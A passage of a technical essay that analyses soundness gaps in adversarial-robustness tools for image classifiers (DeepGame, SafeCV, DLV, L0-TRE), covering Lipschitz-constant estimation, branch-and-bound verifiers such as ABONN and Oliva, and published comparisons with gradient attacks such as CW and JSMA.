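Wicker and colleagues had published a simpler condition for SafeCV, in which ħ is a Lipschitz constant in L1 and ℓ is the smallest confidence gap at a change of class. If τ ≤ 2ℓ/ħ and the search finds no adversarial example on the grid within distance d, they conclude that none exists anywhere within d. They claim only safety, so their theorem avoids the problem with DeepGame's two-sided estimate, but it has two other problems.

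First, the balls are too small. SafeCV's theorem uses L1 balls of radius τ/2 around the grid points. With two pixels, each grid cell is a square with sides of length τ, and its centre is at an L1 distance of τ from every corner, twice the radius of the balls. The ball around each corner is a diamond that covers a triangle of area τ²/8 inside the cell. The four triangles together cover half of the cell, and an adversarial example could lie anywhere in the other half. In three dimensions the balls cover only a sixth of the cell, and in n dimensions they cover 1/n! of it, which for an MNIST digit is less than one part in 10¹⁹³⁰.

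Wicker and colleagues say that other distances can replace L1, provided that the balls cover the region. L∞ balls of radius τ/2 cover it because they are cubes that fit together without gaps. But ħ must then be a Lipschitz constant in L∞, which can be up to n times the L1 constant, so τ may have to be up to 784 times smaller for an MNIST digit.

The second problem is that ℓ is always zero. Wicker and colleagues define ℓ as the smallest difference, over all pairs of images in different classes, between the network's confidence in the first image's class on the first image and on the second. Two images just on either side of a class boundary have almost the same confidences, and the difference shrinks towards zero as they approach each other, so no positive τ can satisfy the condition.

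They suggest estimating ℓ from the training and test images, or computing it with guarantees by reachability analysis, which finds the range of outputs a network can produce. Estimating ℓ from the images would probably give a positive number, but only because few of those images lie right next to a boundary. An exact computation would return zero. DeepGame's margin avoids this problem because it is measured at each grid point, so it can stay positive throughout a safe region.

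### Estimating a Lipschitz constant

DeepGame's condition also requires values for the Lipschitz constants. Wu and colleagues assume that these are known, and Wu's thesis calls this assumption the method's key potential limitation. According to the DeepGame paper, a loose constant is easy to compute, but a tighter one would improve performance. A constant ten times too large makes the required step ten times smaller, which multiplies the number of grid points for an MNIST digit by about 10⁷⁸⁴.

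A constant that is too small is worse than one that is too large, because it invalidates the guarantee. A black-box tool can estimate the constant by comparing the network's outputs on many pairs of images and recording the steepest change, but a steeper change may exist between images it has not tried. A reliable upper limit generally requires the network's parameters, even though the search itself can run without them.

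A logit of a ReLU network is linear as long as no ReLU switches on or off, so its exact Lipschitz constant is the slope of its steepest linear piece. A network with only 200 ReLUs has 2²⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. Many of these never occur, but working out which ones do is also hard. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) lists exact methods, all of which take exponential time. Some use mixed-integer programming, and others use branch and bound, which splits a problem into smaller cases and discards those that cannot contain the answer.

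The easiest way to get an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant is to multiply the layers' norms, where a layer's norm is the most it can stretch a change in its input. The 2026 paper calls this the "trivial bound". It can be loose even for a very small network. For example, a network with one input x and two hidden neurons, h₁ = max(x, 0) and h₂ = max(−x, 0), outputs h₁ + h₂, which equals |x|, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The first layer turns a change of 1 in x into changes of 1 and −1, which have an L2 length of √2, and the second layer can stretch a change by another factor of √2. The product is 2, twice the true value, because the calculation ignores that the two neurons are never both active.

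LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives the exact answer here. It starts from the fact that the slope of a ReLU between any two points lies between 0 and 1. If a neuron's input changes by Δz and its output by Δh, then Δh² ≤ Δh·Δz. For the two neurons above, this gives

Δh₁² ≤ Δh₁·Δx and Δh₂² ≤ −Δh₂·Δx

Let s = Δh₁ + Δh₂ be the change in the network's output, and let q = Δh₁ − Δh₂. Adding the two inequalities gives s² + q² ≤ 2qΔx, so s² ≤ 2qΔx − q². The right-hand side is at most Δx², so the output never changes by more than x does.

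In this example, adding the inequalities with equal weights was enough. For a larger network, LipSDP searches for the weights that prove the smallest constant. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that this search is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem with a condition on the eigenvalues of a matrix. Standard solvers are efficient if the matrix is not too large. The original LipSDP paper also allowed weights that link different neurons, but other researchers found counterexamples to that version. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) avoids the counterexamples by giving each neuron its own weight, as in the example above.

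LipSDP's matrix grows with the depth of the network, which limits its use on large ones. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), LipSDP's bounds are often tight, and those of a newer method, ECLipsE, are nearly as tight in experiments. ECLipsE works through the network one layer at a time and stores only a fixed number of matrices, so its memory use does not grow with depth.

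These methods bound the slope over all possible inputs, in the L2 distance. Even an exact constant can therefore be much too large for one image if the function is steepest elsewhere. Wu and colleagues mention several alternatives. Fast-Lin, Fast-Lip and CROWN derive bounds from the layers' formulas, but cannot improve them with more computing time. DeepGO, a tool by Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, instead updates its estimate of the constant as it searches. A tighter constant allows larger steps, but the number of grid points still grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that verification remains hard even when the constant is known.

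### Ordinary images are already a grid

The Lipschitz constant is unnecessary if the guarantee only needs to cover 8-bit images. Their pixel values are whole numbers, so after scaling to the range from 0 to 1, every such image lies on a grid with τ = 1/255. A full search of that grid, like DLV's search in unit steps, covers all of these images, so the nearest adversarial example it finds is exactly the nearest one among them, with no error of ½·d(k, τ). The argument also works for L0.

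It does not cover programs that pass fractional pixel values directly to the network, as many attacks do before they round their results. The main difficulty, however, is that there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible MNIST images, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. Limiting the search to a small distance helps more in L2 than in L∞. In L∞, changing each pixel by at most one level already gives the 3⁷⁸⁴ images that made DLV's unit-step search impractical. In L2, a radius of two levels, or 0.0078, contains about 2.5 × 10¹¹ images, which a computer checking a million a second would finish in about three days.

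Under the L0 norm, there are 199,920 ways to change one pixel of an MNIST digit and about 2 × 10¹⁰ ways to change two. At a million images a second, the two-pixel search would take less than six hours and a three-pixel search about 42 years.

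## Lower bounds: A*, alpha–beta pruning and complete verifiers

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) can find an adversarial example at a certain distance, which gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest one, but proving a lower bound requires ruling out every nearer example. DeepGame computes its lower bounds with two older search algorithms, A* for the cooperative game and alpha–beta pruning for the competitive one. Both search the same enormous tree as MCTS, one image at a time, and their lower bounds stayed far below the upper bounds. Verifiers based on branch and bound rule out whole regions of images at once, and two of them from 2025 use search methods to decide which region to examine next.

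### A* and distances that do not add up

A* finds the shortest route between two points, for example on a road map. It adds the length of each route so far to an estimate of the distance remaining, then extends the route with the lowest total. If the estimate never exceeds the true remaining distance, it is called admissible, and the first route that A* completes is the shortest.

In DeepGame, the places are images and the destination is any adversarial example. For an image α′, the total is

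‖α′ − α‖ + g(α′) / max_c (ħ_own + ħ_c)

The first term is the distance from the original image α to α′. The second is the confidence margin of α′ divided by the largest sum of two Lipschitz constants. This gives the radius of a ball around α′ in which the class cannot change. Wu and colleagues prove that the second term never exceeds the distance from α′ to the nearest misclassified image, and conclude that it is admissible.

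The conclusion holds only if the two distances add up to the quantity that the search minimises, as they do on a road. DeepGame minimises the straight-line distance from the original image to the final one, which in L2 can be shorter than the sum of the two distances. For example, with two pixels and distances measured in steps of τ, if the original image is at (0, 0) and the nearest adversarial example is at (1, 1), the L2 distance between them is √2, or about 1.41. At (1, 0), the search has covered a distance of 1 and has 1 left to go, so the second term can be as high as 1 and the total as high as 2.

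An overestimate like this can make A* return the wrong adversarial example. Suppose an image has three pixels and adversarial examples at (1, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, −1). The estimates below are consistent with a Lipschitz constant, and every image not listed has a total above 1.73.

| Image | Distance so far | Estimated rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.90 |
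| (−1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| (−1, −1, 0) | 1.41 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| (−1, −1, −1), adversarial | 1.73 | 0 | 1.73 |

A* expands the images with totals of 1.50 and 1.61, reaches the adversarial example with 1.73 and stops. It never expands (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0), so it misses the adversarial example at 1.41.

This can be fixed if the search moves pixels only away from their original values, which still lets it reach every image on the grid. Later changes then never cancel earlier ones, so the squared L2 distance of the final image is at least the squared distance so far plus the squared distance of the remaining changes. If a is the distance so far and b is the estimated remaining distance, √(a² + b²) is therefore a safe estimate of the total. It gives 1.35 for (1, 0, 0), and A* then finds the nearer adversarial example first. In L∞, the safe estimate is the larger of a and b. Wu's thesis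 keeps the plain sum, a + b.

### Are all images at one depth equally far away?

While A* runs, DeepGame reports a lower bound. After exploring every node down to some depth, it uses the distance from the original image to the nodes at that depth as the bound. Wu and colleagues state that this requires all of those nodes to be equally far from the image.

In L2, images that take the same number of steps can be at different distances from the original. Ten steps in ten different pixels give a distance of √10·τ, or about 3.2τ, while ten steps in one pixel give 10τ. When a search has finished ten levels, the nearest unvisited image takes eleven steps and is only about 3.3τ away. In L∞, the nearest unvisited image is only τ away, however many levels the search has finished, as long as there are pixels left to change.

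Both parts of the method work in L1. Each step adds exactly τ to the distance unless it undoes an earlier step or DeepGame cuts it short to keep the pixel between 0 and 1. The total can still be too high for an image in the wrong direction, but along a direct route to the nearest adversarial example it never exceeds the final distance. This is enough for A* to find the nearest adversarial example on the grid. If the search finishes k levels without finding one, the grid contains none within kτ. This result does not cover images between the grid points, and DeepGame's published bounds are in L2.

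### Alpha–beta pruning in the competitive game

A* does not work for feature robustness, because Player I now tries to maximize the distance. An alternative is alpha–beta pruning, a standard algorithm for games between two opponents, such as chess. It computes the value of best play and skips moves that cannot affect that value.

In the four-pixel game, suppose the algorithm has already found that feature F is worth 0.224 to Player I, and turns to feature G. It first examines the reply in which Player II lowers pixel 3, after which Player II can always finish at 0.141. G is therefore worth at most 0.141 to Player I, less than F, so the algorithm can skip Player II's three other replies in G, which cannot raise G's value.

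If the search stops at a fixed depth, it has to assign a value to unfinished plays. DeepGame uses the distance reached so far, which gives a lower bound on the value of the game. The bound also holds in L2 as long as later steps only move pixels further from their original values, because the final distance then cannot be smaller than the current one.

Pruning helps to compare features, but to prove that a feature is robust, the algorithm must still check every way Player II might attack it. Wu and colleagues process one feature per iteration and keep the highest bound found so far. Feature robustness is the maximum over the features, so a proof for one feature gives a lower bound, while an upper bound requires an adversarial example in every feature.

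### The bounds that DeepGame computed

For one MNIST digit, a 4, Wu and colleagues report an L2 upper bound of 2.84 on the maximum safe radius and a lower bound of 0.012. The upper bound is about 237 times the lower one. Changing a single pixel by three of its 255 brightness levels gives a distance of about 0.012. For the CIFAR-10 photograph of a ship, the upper and lower bounds on feature robustness were 1.75 and 0.48 after three iterations.

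An iteration of A* took minutes at first and hours once the tree had grown. Each MNIST image that A* expands can add as many as 1,568 new images to the tree, two for every pixel. The gap between the bounds also widened as the players could change more dimensions.

Even 0.012 is hard to defend as a lower bound. The search covers only the grid, so the possible grid error, which is 14τ for an MNIST digit in L2, must be subtracted from it. Wu and colleagues do not state τ for this run, but the bound limits how small τ can be. A search that has finished k levels has moved at most kτ from the original, so a bound of 0.012 implies that τ is at least 0.012/k. The grid error is then at least 0.168/k, which is smaller than 0.012 only if the search finished more than 14 levels. It probably did not, because choosing 14 of the 784 pixels alone allows more than 10²⁹ combinations.

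The bound of 0.012 seems to come from a much shallower search. Three steps of 1/255 add up to 0.0118, so A* may have finished three levels with the smallest step that an image file can record. In that case, the grid error is 0.055, more than four times the bound. The bound would not hold even for the grid, because changing four pixels by one level each gives an unvisited image at a distance of 0.0078. The true maximum safe radius may well exceed 0.012, but this search does not prove it.

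The 0.48 bound for the ship has the same weakness. If the ten features are equal in size, each contains about 307 colour channels and the grid error within a feature is 8.8τ. The search would have to finish at least nine levels before the error fell below the bound, and there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose nine channels out of 307. With a reliable Lipschitz constant, the margin of the original image alone would give a sound lower bound.

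### L0-TRE: every set of t pixels

L0-TRE measures a perturbation by the number of pixels changed, so an exhaustive search is feasible when that number is very small. To decide whether changing t pixels can alter the class, it tries a grid of values for every set of t pixels while keeping the others fixed. Ruan and colleagues spaced the values 0.25 apart in their experiments, which gives four per pixel. A 784-pixel digit then requires 3,136 images for t = 1, about 4.9 million for t = 2 and 5.1 billion for t = 3. They stopped at t = 2 for digits of this size and at t = 3 for digits shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels.

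For each set of pixels, the tool records the values that reduce the network's confidence in the correct class the most, and it sorts the sets by the size of this drop. It uses the sorted list in two ways:

- For the lower bound, it takes the image with the largest drop. If the network still classifies that image correctly, L0-TRE concludes that no change of t pixels can succeed and raises the lower bound to t.
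- For the upper bound, it applies the changes from the top of the list, one after another, until the class changes. It then restores the original values of any pixels whose change turns out to be unnecessary.

The rule for the lower bound is reliable for two classes but can fail for ten. Suppose the image with the largest drop has a confidence of 0.40 in the correct class and 0.30 in each of two others, so the network still classifies it correctly. Another image in the list may have a smaller drop, to 0.45, but a confidence of 0.50 in a single wrong class. That image is adversarial, but the rule doesn't check it. The published proof has the same error, since it assumes that if any image in the list is misclassified, the one with the largest drop must be too. Comparing the classes of all the images would fix this without more queries, because the network has already evaluated them. Even with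 ten classes, the original rule is reliable whenever the lowest confidence in the correct class stays above 0.5.

The grid spacing leaves another gap. Ruan and colleagues prove that the true minimum confidence is below the grid minimum by at most a Lipschitz constant times half the spacing, with a larger limit when several pixels change, but their rule for the lower bound does not subtract this amount. With four values per pixel, a "lower bound" of 2 therefore means only that none of the tested two-pixel changes succeeded. For t = 1, the tool could close the gap for 8-bit images by trying all 255 other brightness levels at each pixel, which takes only 199,920 queries.

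With these reservations, L0-TRE's two bounds converged far more quickly than DeepGame's. On 5,300 of the shrunken digits, the midpoint between the bounds averaged 1.97 pixels at t = 1 and 2.1 at the end, and the first round took less than a tenth of a second per image. For the image that Ruan and colleagues chose as the worst case, the upper bound started at 27 pixels, and the gap between the bounds fell from 26 to 1 when t rose from 1 to 2. The bounds converge quickly here because most of these digits have adversarial examples only two or three pixels away. If the nearest one required changing ten pixels, the exhaustive part of the search would never reach it.

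Ruan and colleagues ran the first round on five well-known larger networks, using one ImageNet photograph. For AlexNet, the bounds met at 2 pixels. They name VGG-16 as the most robust of the five, with an estimate of 15 pixels. However, a lower bound from the first round can hardly exceed 1, so that estimate is the midpoint between about 1 and 29. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on how good an adversarial example the tool found for each network.

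### Branch and bound

Complete verifiers avoid gaps between grid points because they calculate with ranges of values instead of single images. In the four-pixel classifier, if every pixel may move by up to 0.04, the logit of A cannot fall below 0.40 − 8 × 0.04 = 0.08. This one calculation shows that all of the infinitely many images in the region are in class A, whereas DLV's 80 manipulations of the same size checked only 80 of them.

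ReLUs make a deep network harder to handle, because each one follows one straight line when its input is positive and another when it is negative. Branch and bound deals with them by approximating first and splitting where the approximation is too coarse. Consider a small network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons that both compute max(x, 0). Its output is the first neuron's value minus the second's, plus 0.3. The user wants a proof that the output is always positive. (It is always 0.3, but the verifier does not know this.)

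1. Relax the network. Each neuron's true value is max(x, 0). The verifier allows it to be anything between this and the straight line (x + 1)/2, which joins the values at the two ends of the range.
2. Bound the output. The lowest value that the relaxed network allows occurs at x = 0, where the first neuron can be 0 and the second 0.5. The output is then −0.2.
3. Check the suspect. The verifier runs the real network at x = 0 and gets 0.3, so this was a false alarm.
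4. Split on a neuron. The verifier treats x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 as separate subproblems. Within each, both neurons are linear and need no relaxation, so the lowest output is exactly 0.3. Both subproblems now have a proof, and together they cover the whole range.

In a larger network, a split usually settles only some of the neurons, so the verifier repeats the steps on each subproblem that still produces a false alarm. The result is a tree of subproblems. A branch ends when its bound is positive, and the whole search ends if a suspect turns out to be a real adversarial example. The tree is finite because each split fixes one more ReLU, and the subproblem is linear once all of them are fixed. The method is therefore complete, provided that its bounds are exact for linear subproblems. In the worst case, the number of subproblems still grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs. A network with 512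 ReLUs could require 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, subproblems, so the running time depends heavily on how early the bounds become positive.

Branch and bound determines whether a region of fixed size contains an adversarial example. A user can estimate the maximum safe radius by repeating it on regions of different sizes, since each proof of safety raises the lower bound and each adversarial example reduces the upper bound. A proof for an L∞ radius also holds for the same L2 radius, because no pixel can change by more than the L2 distance of the whole image. Proving an MNIST digit safe for L∞ changes of up to 0.012 would therefore establish DeepGame's L2 figure of 0.012. It would also cover images in which all 784 pixels change by 0.012, which are at an L2 distance of 0.336.

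Researchers compare such verifiers in VNN-COMP, an annual competition. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats αβ-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier with elaborate heuristics, as the state of the art based on the competition's 2022 results.

### From regions to changed pixels

Branch and bound can also answer L0-TRE's question without a grid. These verifiers handle boxes, such as the region in which 28 chosen pixels take any value from 0 to 1 while the others stay fixed. If a verifier proves this box safe, the proof covers every way of changing any of the 28 pixels, including all 378 pairs among them.

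A verifier can cover all 306,936 pairs of pixels in an MNIST digit with 1,540 boxes. It divides the 784 pixels into 56 blocks of 14 and makes a box from each of the 56 × 55 / 2 pairs of blocks, so any two pixels appear together in at least one box. A box may contain an adversarial example that changes three or more pixels, in which case its proof fails. The verifier can then cover that box with smaller ones and try again, down to single pairs if necessary.

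Yuval Shapira, Eran Avneri and Dana Drachsler-Cohen introduced Calzone in 2023. It works on this principle and uses coverings from combinatorics that need fewer boxes. CoVerD, its 2024 successor, chooses among possible coverings by predicting the sizes of their boxes before it builds them. Unlike L0-TRE's lower bound, such a proof covers every value of the changed pixels.

### Monte Carlo tree search inside a verifier

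According to Fukuda and colleagues, branch and bound usually examines subproblems in the order they arise. This wastes time if the region contains an adversarial example, because finding one is enough to disprove robustness. Their verifier, ABONN, uses Monte Carlo tree search to look first where an adversarial example seems most likely.

ABONN scores each subproblem by what they call its counterexample potentiality. The score is −∞ if the bound proves the subproblem safe and +∞ if the suspect is a real adversarial example. After a false alarm, it is

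λ · depth / K + (1 − λ) · p / p_min

where p is the (negative) bound on the output, p_min is the lowest such bound, depth is the number of splits so far, and K is the number of ReLUs in the network. A very negative bound suggests that the property fails by a wide margin. Greater depth means that the verifier has relaxed fewer neurons, so a bound that is still negative is more likely to be right.

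At each node, ABONN moves to the child with the higher value of

score + c · √(2 ln N / n)

where N and n are the numbers of subproblems in the trees below the parent and the child. When it reaches a node without children, it splits the subproblem, bounds both halves and passes the higher of the two scores up the tree. In the paper's example, a network with two inputs, the first split gives bounds of −2.52 and −2.65. Plain branch and bound splits both halves and finds an adversarial example after bounding seven subproblems. ABONN goes straight to the half with −2.65 and needs five.

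This is a better setting for tree search than DeepGame's. ABONN doesn't need random plays, because a bound contains information about every image in the subproblem. It passes the maximum score up the tree instead of an average, which suits a search for a single success. Ordinary scores lie between 0 and 1, the range the bonus is designed for. Once a subproblem is proved, its score becomes −∞ and the search never returns to it, whereas DeepGame keeps returning to unpromising branches.

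The depth term contributes little on networks of realistic size. Fukuda and colleagues set λ to 0.5, so on their smallest CIFAR-10 network, which has 4,852 ReLUs, a subproblem 100 splits down gains only 0.01 from its depth. They found that 0.5 worked best among the values they tried and concluded that depth and bound both matter. But λ also determines how much the bound counts relative to the exploration bonus, which may explain the result just as well. Removing the bonus (c = 0) made ABONN do slightly better on one of the three networks in this test, and c = 0.2 was best on the other two.

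### Results and what they compare

Fukuda and colleagues tested ABONN on 552 problems, each of which was to determine whether an MNIST or CIFAR-10 image is safe within a given L∞ distance. They chose problems of intermediate difficulty for plain branch and bound and set a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. The table shows how many problems each verifier solved.

| Network | ReLUs | Problems | Plain branch and bound | αβ-CROWN | ABONN |
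|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two layers | 512 | 112 | 95 | 96 | 92 |
| MNIST, four layers | 1,024 | 104 | 59 | 43 | 57 |
| CIFAR-10, base | 4,852 | 115 | 27 | 32 | 106 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 6,244 | 101 | 26 | 38 | 75 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 6,756 | 120 | 23 | 40 | 67 |
| Total | | 552 | 230 | 249 | 397 |

Most of ABONN's advantage comes from CIFAR-10. On the four-layer MNIST network, it solved 14 more problems than αβ-CROWN but two fewer than plain branch and bound. On the two-layer MNIST network, it solved slightly fewer than either competitor and averaged 248 seconds, compared with 20 for αβ-CROWN. On the base CIFAR-10 network, it averaged 177 seconds, compared with 782 for plain branch and bound and 700 for αβ-CROWN. The paper's abstract reports speedups over plain branch and bound of up to 15.2 times for MNIST and 24.7 times for CIFAR-10, but the results discussion mentions CIFAR-10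 speedups of 20 to 80 times.

The comparison probably understates αβ-CROWN's performance, because αβ-CROWN is designed for graphics processors and Fukuda and colleagues ran everything on a machine with an eight-core processor. They also did not include a gradient attack. ABONN gains most on problems that have an adversarial example, where PGD is the natural competitor, and the experiments do not show how many of the same adversarial examples PGD would have found in a few seconds.

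The order of exploration does not affect completeness. A proof of safety is a set of subproblems that together cover the region, each with a positive bound, and the verifier can obtain them in any order. Anyone can confirm an adversarial example by running the network, regardless of how the search found it. A selection rule could break completeness only by neglecting some subproblem forever. This cannot happen in a finite tree, because each iteration splits a new subproblem and the verifier discards those it has proved safe.

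By the same argument, ABONN should save nothing when the region is safe, since every branch then needs a proof. Fukuda and colleagues found this for the two-layer MNIST network, but on the deep CIFAR-10 network ABONN was also faster on safe regions. They suggest that its order of exploration led to better choices of which ReLU to split. In the algorithm as they describe it, that choice depends only on the subproblem, so the finished tree should be the same in any order. Their explanation can be right only if the choice in their program also depends on something else, such as what has already been explored.

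### Greedy and annealed search

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, presents another verifier, Oliva. It still ranks subproblems by depth and bound but replaces Monte Carlo tree search with two simpler strategies. The greedy variant always takes the most promising subproblem next. This is quick if the ranking is good, but a misleading early bound can keep the search in one part of the tree for a long time.

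The other variant borrows from simulated annealing, an optimisation method that accepts some worse options early on to avoid getting stuck. In the method's standard form, the probability of accepting an option that is worse by Δ is e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls as the search proceeds. An option that scores 0.1 lower has a 90% chance of acceptance at T = 1 and a 14% chance at T = 0.05. Oliva therefore begins by sampling widely among the subproblems and ends up close to the greedy strategy.

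Zhang and colleagues tested Oliva on 690 problems with five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and report speedups of up to 25 times on MNIST and 80 times on CIFAR-10. As with ABONN, the gains were largest where an adversarial example existed. They also report that repeated runs of the annealed variant found adversarial examples on some problems where ABONN's search did not work well. ABONN follows a fixed rule, so rerunning it builds the same tree, while each annealed run explores in a different random order. Unless the runs are done in parallel, however, the total time to find an adversarial example includes the unsuccessful runs.

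## Perturbation size and running time against gradient attacks

Many users of an attack want a close adversarial example quickly and don't need a proof. The Oxford and Liverpool group compared its tools with gradient attacks on perturbation size and running time in several papers. DeepGame changed slightly fewer pixels than CW, the strongest gradient attack in the comparisons, but it used a greedy version of A*, and CW ran for only 100 iterations. The tools that used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) did no better than CW in the comparisons where both distances clearly measured the same thing.

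### DLV against FGSM and JSMA

Huang and colleagues ran DLV, FGSM and JSMA on 500 randomly chosen MNIST digits. DLV followed a single path through the features of the first hidden layer, with a cap on the number of neurons it could change. The distances are averages over the images on which the attack succeeded.

| Attack | Setting | Success | L1 | L2 | L2 × 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε = 0.1 | 17.5% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 2.2 |
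| FGSM | ε = 0.2 | 70.9% | 0.12 | 0.15 | 4.2 |
| FGSM | ε = 0.4 | 97.2% | 0.25 | 0.32 | 9.0 |
| DLV | 75 neurons | 52.3% | 0.04 | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| DLV | 150 neurons | 79% | 0.06 | 0.22 | 6.2 |
| DLV | 450 neurons | 98% | 0.09 | 0.27 | 7.6 |
| JSMA | 0.1 | 92% | 0.02 | 0.11 | 3.1 |
| JSMA | 0.4 | 99% | 0.02 | 0.11 | 3.1 |

(The JSMA setting is presumably the share of pixels that the attack may change. The paper calls it θ, a symbol it uses elsewhere for the size of each change.)

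The reported distances are too small to be ordinary L1 and L2 distances. FGSM with ε = 0.1 changes every pixel by 0.1 unless the pixel is already at its limit, so over 784 pixels the L1 distance should be in the tens, not 0.06. The numbers fit if Huang and colleagues divided by the size of the image. An average change of 0.06 per pixel means about 60% of the pixels changed by 0.1, and the rest were probably already fully black or white. The root mean square change is then 0.1 × √0.6 = 0.077, which rounds to the 0.08 in the table. The other two FGSM rows fit equally well. Multiplying the reported L2 distance by √784 = 28 gives the usual L2 distance, shown in the last column.

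Huang and colleagues compare the three rows with the highest success rates and conclude that JSMA finds the closest adversarial examples, followed by DLV and then FGSM. In L2, the order of DLV and FGSM depends on which ε is counted for each image. FGSM changes an image by the full ε even when a smaller ε would do, and 70.9% of the images already had an adversarial example at ε = 0.2. Counting each image at the smallest of the three ε values that works lowers FGSM's average L2 distance from 0.32 to about 0.18, well below DLV's 0.27. This assumes that images misclassified at one value stay misclassified at larger ones. On the same assumption, FGSM's average L1 distance falls to about 0.14, which is still more than DLV's 0.09.

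DLV did better than JSMA on one image of a 7, where it started in the input layer and MCTS chose the order of the features. Both methods made the network classify the digit as a 3. If each altered pixel moved by the full range from 0 to 1, the reported distances correspond to 22 to 24 pixels for JSMA and 15 or 16 for DLV. FGSM needed ε = 0.4 to change the class of the same digit. This comparison is weak evidence because it uses one image, but that image is the only one in the paper on which DLV and JSMA made the same kind of change to the same layer.

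DLV took one to two minutes per image on a laptop. JSMA took about ten minutes, but that covered all ten classes, so Huang and colleagues call the two running times similar. FGSM was the fastest because it handles many images at once.

### SafeCV against borrowed figures

Wicker and colleagues ran SafeCV for one minute per image on 1,000 random images from MNIST and 1,000 from CIFAR-10, and measured how much of each image it changed. They copied the averages for the competing attacks from Carlini and Wagner's paper rather than running those attacks themselves. JSMA-F computes saliency from the confidence scores, and JSMA-Z from the logits.

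| L0 distance | SafeCV | CW | JSMA-F | JSMA-Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14.1 | 8.5 | 17 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | 5.8 | 25 | 20 |

On MNIST, SafeCV changed 66% more pixels than CW and somewhat fewer than JSMA. The CW and JSMA results come from other networks and images, so the small lead over JSMA could be due to a difference in the networks.

Another problem is that the CIFAR-10 row mixes units, as Wicker and colleagues mention in a footnote. CW's 5.8 is a count of pixels, while the other numbers are counts of colour channels, so CW's true figure in channels lies between 5.8 and 17.4. The paper does not discuss what this implies for SafeCV, which changes all three channels of a pixel in one move. Its nine channels would be only about three pixels, so it would have beaten CW. That is hard to believe, because the same group later counted pixels and reported an average of 9.19 for SafeCV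 on CIFAR-10. The 9 in the table was probably also a number of pixels, which would put SafeCV behind CW on both datasets.

The averages may also include images that the network misclassified before any change. Wu and colleagues warn that some tools record a distance of zero for such images, which lowers the average because the formula divides by all 1,000 images. This hardly matters for an MNIST network that is over 99% accurate. On CIFAR-10, if a fifth of the images counted as zero, an overall average of 9 would mean an average of 11.25 for the others.

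Wicker and colleagues reported that JSMA takes several minutes per image and CW ten times as long, so SafeCV's running time of a minute looked short. Wu and colleagues later measured averages of about 3 seconds for JSMA and 17 seconds for CW on MNIST. This large a difference between the papers has more to do with implementations and hardware than with the attacks.

SafeCV was much faster on a network that recognises traffic lights in dashboard photographs. It took about 0.3 seconds per image, including reading and writing files, and changed 4.85 of the 37,632 colour channels on average. It succeeded in all 500 attempts to turn another result into "green", with an average of 3.23 changes. Wicker and colleagues did not run a gradient attack on this network. Since changing a single pixel was enough for some photographs, JSMA or CW might have been just as fast.

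### Six tools on the same images

Wu and colleagues ran the fairest of the comparisons. They trained one network for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, took the first 1,000 test images from each dataset, dropped those the network misclassified, and gave every tool up to ten minutes per image. Distance is the number of changed pixels, and each entry gives the mean and standard deviation.

| Tool | MNIST, pixels | CIFAR-10, pixels | MNIST, seconds | CIFAR-10, seconds |
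|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | 6.11 ± 2.48 | 2.86 ± 1.97 | 4.06 ± 1.62 | 5.12 ± 3.62 |
| CW | 7.07 ± 4.91 | 3.52 ± 2.67 | 17.06 ± 1.80 | 15.61 ± 5.84 |
| L0-TRE | 10.85 ± 6.15 | 2.62 ± 2.55 | 0.17 ± 0.06 | 0.25 ± 0.05 |
| DLV | 13.02 ± 5.34 | 3.52 ± 2.23 | 180.79 ± 64.01 | 157.72 ± 21.09 |
| SafeCV | 27.96 ± 17.77 | 9.19 ± 9.42 | 12.37 ± 7.71 | 26.31 ± 78.38 |
| JSMA | 33.86 ± 22.07 | 19.61 ± 20.94 | 3.16 ± 2.62 | 0.79 ± 1.15 |

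DeepGame changed the fewest pixels on MNIST, and L0-TRE changed the fewest on CIFAR-10, where it was also the fastest. With roughly 1,000 images per tool, DeepGame's lead of 0.96 pixels over CW on MNIST is more than five standard errors, so chance does not explain it, but CW's settings might. CW ran for at most 100 iterations, whereas Carlini and Wagner used 10,000 steps in their own tests. It finished in 17 of the 600 seconds allowed, so it could have run about 35 times as long.

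JSMA was also at a disadvantage. It is a targeted attack, and Wu and colleagues say they used it to target "all classes except the correct one". If they averaged the results over the nine wrong classes, JSMA's average included distant classes, while the other tools could stop at the nearest one.

The paper gives no success rates, and averaging only over successes can make a tool that fails often look better than it is. In the earlier comparison, for example, DLV's average L2 distance was 0.19 when it could change 75 neurons and 0.27 when it could change 450, but with the 75-neuron limit it failed on nearly half the images, presumably the harder ones. DeepGame's settings limited it to an L0 distance of 30, and any image that needed more would have been left out of its average. Unless a separate group of hard images failed altogether, this limit probably had little effect, since 30 is more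 than nine standard deviations above DeepGame's MNIST mean.

The choice of L0 also affects the ranking, because FGSM and PGD change most of an image's pixels and would come last in such a table. DeepGame set each pixel it changed to black or white, which keeps the number of changed pixels low but makes each change as visible as possible. Turning a black pixel white gives an L∞ distance of 1, the maximum, while FGSM fooled the network on 97.2% of the digits in the DLV comparison with a change of 0.4. The group did not publish a comparison in which one of its search tools beat CW in L2 or L∞.

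### Measuring a change instead of predicting it

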